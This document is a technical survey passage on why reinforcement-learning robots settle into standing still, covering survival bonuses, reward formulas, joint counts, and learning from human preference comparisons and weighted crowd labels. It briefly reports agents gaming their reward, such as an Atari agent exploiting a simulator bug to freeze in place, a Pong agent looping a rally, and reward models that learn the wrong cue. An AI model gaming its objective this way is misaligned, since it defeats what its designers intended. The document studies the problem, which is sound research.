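Agents can also stand still by exploiting a bug. In the same study, agents flying a plane in an old Atari game received reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. This mostly worked well, and agents with larger networks flew better. But some agents found a fault in the simulator that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

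### What current training does about it

Designers of walking robots have since changed the task. They now usually give the robot a commanded velocity and reward it for matching that velocity, so standing still is correct only when the command is zero. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, set the command to zero 20% of the time to teach the robot to stand still, because otherwise it would keep stepping on the spot.

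A robot can earn much of the reward by standing still when it is commanded to move slowly. A common reward formula is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses it for several legged robots. A standing robot gets only 2% of the maximum when the command is 1 metre per second, but 70% when it is 0.3. At 2 metres per second, standing and a first slow step both earn practically nothing, so the formula gives the robot almost no incentive to start moving. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) adds a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command, so that a robot can slow down to climb an obstacle as long as it keeps advancing.

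Researchers still use the survival bonus. Seo and colleagues keep one among fewer than ten reward terms. *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025) gives survival a weight of 5 per step, while its weights for imitating a recorded human walk total 0.22. *Bridging the Gap* gets a similar effect for one humanoid with a termination penalty of 200, equal to the reward for 200 steps of perfect forward tracking.

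The main change is the timing of penalties. Seo and colleagues start with weak penalties and strengthen them as the robots stay up longer, much as Knox and colleagues had proposed for cars. Their robots learn to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and the method works with PPO as well as with the two faster algorithms they recommend. *GeCCo* (2025) starts its penalties at zero and raises them as the task gets harder. It also ends the episode, as it would after a fall, if the robot makes no progress to its next foothold for eight seconds.

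*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) makes the early task easier by tilting gravity, as if the robot were walking downhill. The tilt and its accompanying reward terms then fade out, leaving the ordinary reward. This can help a robot that would otherwise fail to discover walking, but if the ordinary reward favours standing over walking, the robot may go back to standing still once the help is gone.

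Designers disagree about what to teach first. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) starts with slow walking and adds standing later, while *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) starts with an upright posture and leaves walking until last. The second order looks riskier given the older experiments, but each paper combines its order with many other changes, so comparing them doesn't show which order is better.

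Penalties on movement need care even when the robot has somewhere to go. *S2M-Trek* (2026) trains a robot on wheeled legs to carry loose balls on a plate. The easiest way for the robot to keep the balls still is to stand still itself, so the reward penalises the balls' sideways motion lightly, at 0.05, and their bouncing more heavily, at 0.25.

Published rewards like these have usually been revised many times. All eight of the driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looked right. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) suggests that the same is probably true of much work on legged robots, and notes that papers often leave it out. Robots that stood still during this process would mostly have gone unreported, so the published cases can't show how common the problem is.

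## What more joints change, from hopper to humanoid

The robots in these experiments range from a one-legged hopper with 3 motors to humanoids with 17 or more. More joints might widen the gap between an easy behaviour, such as standing still, and the behaviour the designers want. That gap could be in reward, if walking earns much more than standing; in discovery, if trial and error rarely produces a walk; or in recognition, if judges and reward models struggle to tell a promising movement from a useless one.

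Discovery gets harder with more joints, but much more slowly than a simple calculation suggests. The reward gap shows no steady trend, and the evidence about recognition is indirect.

### How much more walking earns

The table compares four standard robots. The counts and bonuses come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, and *RLDISCOVER* (2026) lists the same counts. The trained returns are for the new method in *NASDAQ* (2026), averaged over five runs of a million time steps each. A robot that just stands earns the survival bonus 1,000 times, minus small penalties for effort.

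| Robot | Observations | Driven joints | Survival bonus per step | Return for standing 1,000 steps | Return of a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 1 | about 1,000 | 2,856 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 1 | about 1,000 | 6,077 |
| Ant | 105 | 8 | 1 | about 1,000 | 7,871 |
| Humanoid | 348 | 17 | 5 | about 5,000 | 9,938 |

Standing earns 35% as much as the trained policy on the hopper, 16% on the walker, 13% on the ant and 50% on the humanoid. The gap is smallest for the humanoid, which has the most joints, but only because its bonus is five times as large as the others'. If the trained humanoid stayed up and moved in exactly the same way with a bonus of 1, it would earn about 5,900. Standing would earn 17% of that, close to the 16% for the walker, which has about a third as many joints.

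Without the bonus, the returns mostly measure speed. They imply an average of at least 1.9 metres per second for the hopper, 5.1 for the walker and 6.9 for the ant. The humanoid's formula multiplies speed by 1.25, so its return implies about 4 metres per second. Any standing robot has zero speed, so the gap in intended reward between standing and a good gait comes from the speed of the gait. That speed probably depends on leg length and motor strength at least as much as on the number of joints.

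### Standing is also a skill

Standing still is easier for some of the four robots than for others. The ant has four legs and starts with its torso 0.75 metres above the ground. Its episode continues as long as the torso stays between 0.2 and 1 metre, so it can slump a long way. The humanoid's torso starts at 1.4 metres and has to stay above 1 metre. According to *RN-D* (2026), a humanoid that receives random commands has an average return of 120. At a reward of 5 per step, that is about 24 steps, or a third of a second.

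Even after a fair amount of training, this may not change much. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), humanoids trained with PPO earned 671 after a million steps of experience and 942 after three million. The larger figure corresponds to about 190 steps, less than three seconds of a 15-second episode. These robots couldn't stand yet, so they hadn't got stuck standing still.

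Returns near 5,000 are harder to interpret. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) reports 4,964 for TD3 and 4,988 for SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and gets extra reward for keeping its actions varied. A humanoid would earn about 5,000 by standing for the whole episode, or by running at 4 metres per second and falling halfway through. The scores varied by several hundred points, which suggests that the robots weren't all standing, but someone would have to watch them to be sure.

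Balance can be hard even when other movements of the same body are easy. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares eight algorithms on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. All eight scored between 777 and 968 on crawling, but none scored above 136 on the harder of two balancing tasks, in which the robot stands on an unstable board. The tasks have different reward formulas, and an unstable board is much more demanding than a floor, but the robot has the same joints in both, so the number of joints can't explain the difference.

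A humanoid robot falls over at first, so a crowd that settles for one that stands is accepting a skill that took a good deal of training.

### A toy model of discovery

A crude, made-up model shows why one might expect extra joints to make walking almost impossible to discover. Suppose a clip shows good walking only if every joint moves correctly, and each joint does so by chance half the time, independently of the others. With N joints, the chance of a good clip is (1/2)ᴺ.

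Now suppose the judges see 1,400 clips, enough for 700 comparisons. The expected number of good clips is about 175 for the hopper (3 joints), 22 for the walker (6 joints), between 5 and 6 for the ant (8 joints), and 0.01 for the humanoid (17 joints). The humanoid's judges will therefore almost certainly never see a good clip.

On average, the humanoid would produce one good clip in about 131,000. At a second and a half per clip, that is 55 hours of movement, which a simulator can easily supply. The robot might therefore walk well several times during training with nobody watching. The reward model would have to score good walking highly without having been trained on an example of it.

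Extra joints matter less than the model implies, partly because not every joint has to be right. Six of the humanoid's 17 driven joints are in its arms. If the arms can do almost anything, only 11 joints have to be right, and the expected number of good clips rises to 0.7. The legs also make the same movements half a stride apart. If the policy learns one leg's movement and mirrors it, only the three waist joints and four joints in one leg have to be right, and the expected number rises to 11. Seo and colleagues used this symmetry to train their humanoids and found that it sped up learning.

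Partial success also helps. Among 1,400 random clips of the humanoid, there is about a four in five chance that at least one has 15 or more of the 17 joints right. If judges can see that such a clip is nearly right, they will prefer it, and training will make similar movements more common, so the next batch will come from a much better policy. This doesn't work if a nearly correct movement looks no better than a bad one, as when a first step ends in a fall.

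Most algorithms can learn from small random changes to the actions, without needing a complete success first. If every joint receives independent random changes of the same size, any one coordinated movement gets a third of the total variance in the hopper and a seventeenth in the humanoid. The useful share is therefore about six times smaller in the humanoid, whereas in the toy model success becomes 16,000 times rarer.

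Even a sixfold loss is a problem. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent noise across more than 20 motors restricts a robot's effective movement, an effect called vanishing exploration. Its remedy multiplies each joint's noise by a learned weight. The weights always average 1, so more noise in one joint means less in the others, and the policy can keep important joints steady while exploring with the rest. On a basketball task and the harder balancing task from HumanoidBench, the method scored 1.8 and 3.5 times as high as a strong competitor, respectively.

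In the toy model, each joint has an even chance of moving correctly for a whole clip. That chance is too high, because a clip of a second and a half contains 100 separate commands to each of the humanoid's motors.

### How much harder discovery gets in practice

Comparing algorithms gives a rough idea of the real effect of extra joints. In *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO earned 83% as much as SAC on the hopper, 69% on the ant and 11% on the humanoid. The humanoid's large bonus magnifies this difference because a fall loses more reward. The paper's own method earned a return of 1,570 on the humanoid, against PPO's 781, but its results varied greatly between random seeds. Both methods solved more complex humanoid tasks when they had enough experience, so the extra joints seem to have slowed learning rather than prevented it.

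*Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider range of bodies, from a hopper with 3 motors to the lower half of a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles. Its method uses the simulator's equations to calculate how each action affects the reward, whereas PPO infers this from trial and error. The method earned 41% more reward than PPO on the ant, which has 8 motors, and about 60% more on the body with 152 muscles. PPO therefore earned 71% as much as the other method on the ant and a little over 60% as much on the larger body, which has 19 times as many actions. If discovery worked as it does in the toy model, PPO would have learned nothing on the larger body.

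These comparisons measure average reward, which doesn't show whether a robot has stopped at a local optimum. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, looked at the behaviour more closely. They used a version of PPO to train three robots on obstacle courses: a walker with 6 driven joints that moves only in a vertical plane, a four-legged robot with 8, and a humanoid with 21. The walker learned to jump over hurdles and crouch under platforms whatever the random seed, and the four-legged robot's results varied only slightly. The humanoid's results varied a great deal between runs with identical settings.

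Some of the humanoid's variations coincided with slower learning or a lower final reward, which Heess and colleagues took as a sign of local optima. Others didn't affect the reward, so they were probably different ways of solving the same problem. They attribute the difficulty largely to the humanoid's many degrees of freedom, which let it exploit whatever the task leaves unspecified and settle into "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Still, several of the humanoids trained on each type of terrain learned to move well.

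The survival bonus was too small to explain these local optima. Heess and colleagues' humanoid received only 0.02 per step, the same reward as for moving at 2 centimetres per second, so standing still for 1,000 steps would have earned just 20. With so little reward for standing still, the humanoids learned odd ways of moving instead. This supports the idea that complex bodies have more local optima, but it doesn't suggest that standing still is the usual one.

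The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the joints. The walker can't fall sideways, the four-legged robot is naturally stable, and each robot has its own reward formula. A cleaner test would lock some of the humanoid's joints and train it again with everything else unchanged.

### Sitting up instead of standing up

The timing of rewards can leave a humanoid stuck in an easy behaviour, however many joints it has. In one task from *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a simulated humanoid lies on its back and has to raise its torso to 1.1 metres. The reward at each step is the torso's height in metres minus 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Sitting up increases the reward immediately, but getting to its feet takes a long sequence of movements that increases the reward only later.

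The robot has an exact simulation of its own body and chooses its actions by planning ahead. With a short planning horizon, it quickly sat up but got no further, because its plans ended too soon to include standing. It learned to stand consistently once the planner added a learned estimate of the future reward available from the last position in each plan. The planner also favoured positions where six such estimates differed, which encouraged the robot to try unfamiliar ones. Learning to stand consistently took 96 seconds of simulated experience, with plans that covered about half a second.

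The same paper also trained a five-fingered hand to turn a cube. The hand has many joints too, but it didn't need long plans, since each small turn in the right direction shows progress immediately. Getting up was difficult because the reward for standing came only after a delay. Judges who watch clips of a second or two face a similar limitation, and may well prefer a robot that is sitting up to one that is rolling over to stand.

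### Humanoids that learn quickly

A humanoid can walk with a simple policy. Mania and colleagues' random search succeeded with linear policies of a few thousand weights, in which the force at each joint is a weighted sum of the observations. The search changes the whole policy instead of each separate action, so it also avoids nudging the joints independently.

Training has also become much faster. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one graphics card, whereas earlier algorithms had failed at many of them after 48 hours. They ran many simulations in parallel and learned from unusually large batches of stored experience. For the real robot, they trained only 12 joints and kept the arms and waist fixed. By December 2025, they could train all the joints at once in 15 minutes.

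*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer algorithm with PPO on robots of very different complexity. The two performed about equally on four-legged robots and simple grippers, but the newer algorithm did much better on humanoids and many-fingered hands. It cut the training time for a walk that worked on a real humanoid from hours to minutes. Kim and colleagues say this is because PPO discards its experience after each round of learning, which becomes wasteful when a robot can move in very many ways. The newer algorithm stores and reuses up to 10 million steps of experience. It also repeats the same random nudge for several steps, so that the robot makes a recognisable movement instead of trembling.

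More joints therefore still affect which algorithm works best, but they no longer prevent a humanoid from learning to walk. However, all these results rely on a written reward that the computer can calculate at every step. With a reward model trained on a crowd's answers, a faster algorithm would also sooner find behaviour that the model scores too highly.

### What judges and reward models can tell apart

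A more complex body gives a reward model more inputs from which it can learn the wrong thing. The observation counts in the table overstate the difference, because only 45 of the humanoid's 348 observations describe the positions and speeds of its joints and torso. The rest are quantities such as forces and the distribution of mass. The ant has 27 observations of position and speed, and all 11 of the hopper's are of this kind. But a reward model that receives every observation still has to learn which ones matter.

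Some irrelevant observations will match the judges' answers by luck. If the reward model learns from 100 comparisons, an observation unrelated to which clip is better has about a 0.35% chance of agreeing with the judges at least 65 times or disagreeing at least 65 times. The expected number of such coincidences is 0.04 among 11 irrelevant observations and about 1.2 among 348. With 700 comparisons, a 65% match or mismatch practically never happens by chance.

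More data won't remove a correlation that really exists in the clips. Suppose the judges want the robot to walk, but in 70% of the comparisons one robot falls over and the other stays upright, and the judges always choose the upright one. In the remaining 30%, both robots are upright and the judges choose whichever walks better. A reward model based only on whether the torso is upright gets all of the first group and half of the second right, so its accuracy is 85%. It would score just as well on new comparisons of the same kind and give standing still the highest reward.

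Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of error, called reward misidentification, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their reward models made very few errors on new comparisons but still produced bad policies. Training on the learned reward led the agents into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant observations, mistakes in the preferences and missing information about the agent's situation all made the problem worse. The experiments varied the observations and the preferences, not the number of joints, so the claim that a humanoid would be affected more than a hopper is only an inference.

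Extra joints may even be an advantage when people judge the behaviour, because people can notice faults that a formula misses. When Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid with FastTD3 on a reward that other researchers had tuned for PPO, its abrupt arm movements made the gait unusable on a real robot, although PPO had produced a natural walk from the same reward. Stronger penalties fixed the arms, but PPO trained on the new reward produced a walk that was too slow. Seo and colleagues concluded that the return may not show whether a gait is usable in practice. Someone watching a short clip would probably have seen the problem with the arms.

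Judges are likely to have more trouble early in training, when most clips of a humanoid show it falling over. It is much harder to say which of two falls is closer to walking than to choose between a fall and a walk.

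## Hired judges comparing clips of simulated robots

Preference comparisons became a practical way to train simulated robots in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues hired contractors as judges. The contractors were unfamiliar with the robots and the algorithm. They read a short description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, averaging three to five seconds per pair. The 700 comparisons used to train each robot therefore took less than an hour of human time.

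In five of the eight tasks, a robot (a hopper, walker, ant, half-cheetah or swimmer) had to travel. In the other three, the agent had to touch a target with a robot arm, balance one pole, or balance two. Each task had a reward formula that the agent could not see.

The researchers also trained agents on synthetic answers from software that always chose the clip with more hidden reward. They used 350, 700 or 1,400 of these answers, compared with 700 human labels. With 700 synthetic answers, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained directly on the hidden reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the directly trained agents, perhaps because the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

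On the ant, human answers worked clearly better than synthetic ones. On the other tasks, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of five. The hopper's progress with human labels was also irregular, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to one contractor who departed from the labelling schedule. Because time was short, a member of the research team labelled the half-cheetah and the arm, so those two runs don't show what the robots would have learned from outsiders.

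The contractors were a crowd only in a loose sense. They signed up for time slots and judged whatever pairs of clips the server sent them, and the system stored one judgment per pair. The paper doesn't describe showing the same pair to two judges or taking a vote. In discussing Atari games, it does mention that different contractors labelling the same run may have been inconsistent, so some agents learned from several people's pooled answers.

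To allow for mistakes, the system assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer therefore never fell below 5%, so one careless answer could add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the reward model's loss, however confident its prediction.

### What the instructions put first

The contractors' instructions told them to choose the clip in which better things happen and to consider only what they could see in it. They then ranked what mattered for each robot:

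| Robot | What counts first | What breaks a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Moving right; moving left is worse than not moving | Height of the robot's centre |
| Walker | Moving right | Height of the robot's centre |
| Ant | Standing upright or, failing that, height | Speed to the right |
| Half-cheetah | Moving right as fast as possible | None |
| Swimmer | Moving right as fast as possible | None |

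Judges prefer a hopper that stands still to one that drifts left. They also prefer it to one that lies on the ground, because neither is moving and the standing robot is taller. An untrained hopper often drifts left or lies on the ground, so standing still wins many of the early comparisons.

A judge who follows the instructions should prefer a clip of a hopper toppling to the right over a clip of one standing, because the toppling hopper is moving right. But clips from after the fall show the robot lying down, and those lose to clips of standing. A reward model that has learned both preferences will probably score standing above falling over a whole episode.

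A first attempt at hopping is more likely to lose to standing still. The robot has to crouch before it can jump, and a beginner's jump may hardly move it. If the judge calls the movement a rough tie, the tiebreaker favours the taller robot, which is the one standing still. Training can get past this problem, since the same researchers taught the hopper to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons of their own.

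### The ant

Under the instructions for the ant, judges should prefer an ant that stands upright and does nothing over any ant that has fallen, however fast the fallen one slides. Between two upright ants they should prefer the faster one, so an ant that walks upright ranks above one that only stands.

What the judges can teach therefore depends on what the clips show. Suppose an untrained ant is upright in 30% of its clips. If the system pairs clips at random, 42% of the pairs show one upright ant and one fallen ant, and the judge always picks the upright one. Only 9% show two upright ants, and only these pairs can teach the reward model that walking is better than standing. Once the ant is upright in 90% of its clips, 81% of the pairs are of this kind. The judges therefore teach posture first and speed later, even though their instructions stay the same.

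Christiano and colleagues think human labels probably did so well on this task because the judges were asked to prefer upright ants. They call this useful reward shaping, which means rewarding steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) report in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the ant always flips over early in training, so it has to learn to stay upright before it can learn much about walking.

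The ant's reward formula already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than the judges did. One possible reason is that the judges were told to prefer, of two fallen ants, the one whose body was higher, whereas a fixed bonus gives both nothing. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody trained the ant on human answers without the instruction about standing. It gets some support from the racing game Enduro, where an agent trained on the game's own score rarely discovers how to overtake. The judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers did better.

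The same ordering could be a problem for a less stable robot. To rank every standing ant above every sliding one, a reward model must give more reward for being upright than for the fastest slide in the clips. In effect, the judges create a survival bonus whose size depends on how fast fallen robots move. In Reda and colleagues' experiments, a large survival bonus left the two-legged walker balancing on the spot. The ant can probably tolerate a larger bonus, because it has four legs and can try a small step without losing its balance.

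### When episodes end and when questions stop

Christiano and colleagues removed the usual rule that an episode ends when the robot falls, because an agent can learn part of the task from that rule even if it never sees the reward.

Comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point. If a fall ends the episode and the reward model adds 1 to every prediction, a robot that stays up collects the extra 1 for longer, so the addition works as a survival bonus that no judge asked for. Subtracting 1 instead would give the robot a reason to fall quickly. When every episode has the same length, the constant changes every policy's total reward equally, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns.

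They therefore let episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward. The agent could learn that falling was bad only from the judges' answers. They also dropped the usual penalty for motor effort, since judges can't see how hard a motor is working. Dropping it removed one advantage that standing still has under most reward formulas for walking.

A further experiment tested whether judges need to stay involved throughout training. They compared all the clips at the start, and the agent then maximised the resulting reward without further feedback. This worked badly because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward and the agent moved on to behaviour that the early clips didn't cover. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

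Like standing still, the Pong agent's rally avoids the failures that dominated the early clips but achieves nothing more. With the invented figures for the ant, a system that asked only for comparisons of clips from the untrained robot would learn a lot about staying upright but very little about walking. In the main experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rest came during training at a gradually falling rate.

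### Standing still against lying down

Judges can also be right to prefer a motionless robot. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows two clips of a half-cheetah that is supposed to run. In one it stands still, and in the other it lies down while moving forward a little. The task's formula measures only forward speed, so it ranks lying down higher. Hu and colleagues argue that people would typically choose standing, because a robot lying on the ground is plainly not running.

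The paper gives no count of votes on this pair. Its human labels came from two members of the research team, who gave 100 answers in total and could skip pairs they found hard. The half-cheetah trained on these answers moved more naturally, while one trained on the formula's answers was more aggressive and sometimes rolled over.

The preference for standing over lying down did no harm here because running could still rank above both. It may even have helped by discouraging the robot from falling forward to gain speed, which is probably how Irpan's robot came to travel on its back.

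The instructions also matter. Christiano and colleagues told judges only that the half-cheetah should move right as fast as possible, and a judge who followed this literally would have chosen the robot on the ground.

Hu and colleagues mainly study which clips to show the judge. Many systems choose from everything the robot has done, so judges spend time on behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. In the paper's method, judges see only clips from recent episodes, usually the last ten. The method also makes two smaller changes to how the agent and reward model learn. With 100 synthetic answers, the walker's return was 803, compared with 389 under a popular earlier method and 949 when training on the reward formula itself.

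This could backfire on a robot that has already settled into standing, since its recent clips would all show standing. But the results got worse when the researchers drew a fifth or half of the questions from the robot's whole history. They think the learning algorithm should be what finds new behaviour. Their algorithm, SAC, gives an extra reward for varied actions, and performance suffered when they removed it.

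Humanoids required far more comparisons, even for a task that involved only standing. On that task, the method scored 79 after 5,000 synthetic comparisons and 467 after 10,000, close to the 503 from training on the reward formula. At the contractors' pace in 2017, one person would need 8 to 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons.

### Clips that look the same

Judges can only reward improvements they can see. A robot that shuffles forward at 5 centimetres per second moves 7.5 centimetres in a 1.5-second clip, which is easy to miss. Software that compares clips using the reward formula would detect a difference of a millimetre, so experiments with synthetic answers can make the first steps away from standing look easier to reward than they are for human judges.

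In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured how often people's choices between clips matched the hidden reward. The researchers did the labelling themselves, judging 60 pairs for each size of difference in reward. Their choices matched the hidden reward less often when the two clips were closer in reward. Their instructions for the walker and a four-legged robot put standing upright first, as the 2017 instructions for the ant had.

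Some systems make the problem worse by trying to select informative comparisons. A common method is to train several reward models and pick the pairs of clips on which their predictions disagree most. Suppose two models' estimates of the reward gap between two clips are off by 1 in opposite directions. If the true gap is 0, the models give the first clip probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 of being preferred. If the true gap is 4, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. The same error produces much more disagreement when the clips are nearly tied, so the system keeps choosing near-ties. Mu and colleagues derive this result approximately for models whose errors are equally large on all clips.

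Their remedy is to have the robot practise a range of distinct behaviours before anyone judges it, then favour pairs with different expected rewards. A simulated judge that couldn't distinguish close calls could tell apart 46% of the resulting walker pairs, compared with 24% under the disagreement method. For a four-legged robot learning to walk, the figure rose only slightly, from 36% to 38%.

What a near-tie teaches depends on how the system records it. If the judge can declare a tie, as in 2017, the reward model's penalty is the average of its penalties for the two possible answers:

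penalty = −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

P is the model's predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip. For a tie, the penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when P is 0.5. If the model gives a small step a 73% chance of beating standing, the penalty is 0.81, so training pulls the two scores together. This is useful if the clips are equally good, but if one shows the first hint of a step, the model is trained to give that step no more reward than standing.

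When judges have to choose, they may answer at random. Over many comparisons, random answers have the same effect as ties, but over a few they can look like a preference. If ten coin flips decide between standing and shuffling, there is an 11% chance that one or the other wins at least eight times. An 8–2 result corresponds to a gap of 1.4 between the clips' total rewards, which is larger than the gap in favour of the step in the example above. A majority vote among an odd number of guessing judges doesn't prevent this, because it always produces a winner.

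Systems can also drop pairs of clips that the judge can't choose between. The value of a shuffle then has to be estimated from other comparisons. If some of these show a clear walk beating a robot that stands still, the reward model may learn to give a little reward for a little forward movement. This probably won't work if every clip so far shows a robot standing or nearly standing. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they weren't too common, but ties are very common when the robot is stuck on the spot.

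*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements. Five people each compared the same 105 pairs of clips of a simulated four-legged robot and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. They could also answer "can't decide", which they did for about 60% of the pairs with the smallest differences. When the difference was large enough, everyone always chose a clip. When people chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

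The researchers used the five judges' answers to build a realistic simulated judge, which supplied the training labels. All five had answered the same questions, but their answers were never combined by vote. When the simulated judge could detect only large differences, an ordinary system that compared clips from a single policy failed to reach the target posture within 2,000 questions. The paper's method succeeded by training a new policy from scratch after each reward update and giving it extra reward for behaviour the judge could distinguish from that of earlier policies. Without that extra reward, policies tended to settle into local optima because the judge had too few clear choices.

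### Human labels since 2025

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few recent experiments that train a walking robot on answers from real people. People compared pairs of clips of a walker, giving 100 answers per run, and could skip unclear pairs. The agent learned from a fixed store of recorded behaviour instead of practising for itself. The task's reward formula combines an upright torso with forward speed. When a system chose clearer pairs, people's answers matched the formula 87% of the time and the walker's return was 421. With the disagreement method, the figures were 67% and 266. Training on the formula itself gave a return of 830. Because the formula counts both posture and speed, the return of 421 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from walking and how much from better standing.

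Human labels don't always lower performance. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing synthetic answers with human ones raised the hopper's score from 106 to 109. The walker's score fell from 108 to 91 on one set of recordings and from 66 to 59 on another. But these results are weak evidence about the judges. Mu and colleagues avoided this family of recordings because agents trained on them can do well even when the reward is wrong. If the recordings already include good walking, the agent also doesn't have to discover how to walk.

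Agreement with a reward formula is an imperfect measure of a judge. Someone who prefers the standing half-cheetah to the one lying down would be marked wrong if the formula scored the one lying down higher. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* shows how much human judgments and a formula can differ.

 

That 2025 paper compares one person's choices with a hand-written reward for a drone learning an aerial loop. The person called 76 of 1,000 pairs a tie and agreed with the hand-written reward on only 61% of the rest. The drone trained on the person's answers still flew the loop, in simulation and in reality.

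*MAPL* (2026) describes preference learning for walking robots as relatively unexplored, because a robot has to satisfy several aims at once. It replaces people with several pretrained models that separately evaluate qualities such as speed, stability and smoothness. When people do take part, they often choose between robots that can already walk. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions for a four-legged robot and people rank the resulting behaviours.

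A formula can also rule out standing still before any judge sees a clip. Kadokawa and colleagues required their robot to move forward at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, with only a few lapses allowed per episode, so the judge's answers affected only how it walked.

In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), the agent's reward is a rough formula plus a correction learned from comparisons. In one version, the formula for the walker and a four-legged robot rewards only an upright torso, which on its own would give the robots no reason to move. Synthetic comparisons supplied that reason, and both robots learned faster with the formula and comparisons together than with comparisons alone.

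## Majority labels against weighted labels for walking robots

The contractors in the 2017 study each judged different pairs of clips, so none of them could outvote another. Chhan and colleagues simulated several judges labelling the same pair. They combined the answers either by simple majority or by a weighted vote in which reliable judges counted for more.

### Judges made of software

Each simulated judge tries to choose the clip that earned more of the task's hidden reward. Its answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the rewards multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, β.

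Chhan and colleagues drew each judge's β at random between 0.1 and 10. If one clip earned 1 more unit of reward than the other, a judge with a β of 10 almost always picks it, while a judge with a β of 0.1 picks it 52% of the time. Judges can also give the end of a clip more weight than its beginning, and they press the wrong button up to 20% of the time. Together, these flaws gave most judges the error rates of 15% to 40% mentioned earlier.

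In the main experiments, all the judges share one hidden reward but differ in how careful they are.

### Weighting judges without an answer key

The system infers which judges are careful from how often they agree with each other. Two careful judges agree more often than two careless ones do, because both are usually right. The method, called the spectral meta-learner, comes from *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013).

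Record each answer as +1 for the first clip or −1 for the second. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the covariance between the answers of judges i and j is

(1 − b²)(2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

where p is a judge's accuracy, averaged over the pairs in which the first clip is better and those in which the second is. The imbalance b is 0 when each clip is the better one half the time. This form of the result comes from *Active Semi-supervised Transfer Learning (ASTL) for Offline BCI Calibration* (2018), which applies the method to brain-computer interfaces.

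Suppose there are five judges. Two are right 80% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, and b is 0. The covariance is then just the share of pairs on which two judges agree minus the share on which they disagree:

| Judges | Agree | Disagree | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two good judges | 68% | 32% | 0.36 |
| A good judge and a weak one | 56% | 44% | 0.12 |
| Two weak judges | 52% | 48% | 0.04 |

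We can calculate these covariances without knowing any correct answers, then use them to find each judge's accuracy, p. For a good judge, the covariance with the other good judge times the covariance with a weak one, divided by the covariance between those two, is 0.36 × 0.12 / 0.12 = 0.36. The square root is 0.6, which equals 2p − 1, so p is 0.8. For a weak judge, the same calculation gives 0.12 × 0.04 / 0.12 = 0.04. The square root is 0.2, so p is 0.6. But −0.6 and −0.2 would fit the covariances equally well, so we have to assume that the crowd is right more often than wrong.

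Chhan and colleagues' software weights all the judges at once, using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. These weights make the weighted sum of answers vary most from pair to pair. In the example, each good judge gets about twice the weight of a weak one. If the good judges agree, they outvote all three weak ones. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the weak judges decide by majority. The weighted label is right 84.7% of the time, against 81.5% for a plain majority and 80% for a good judge alone.

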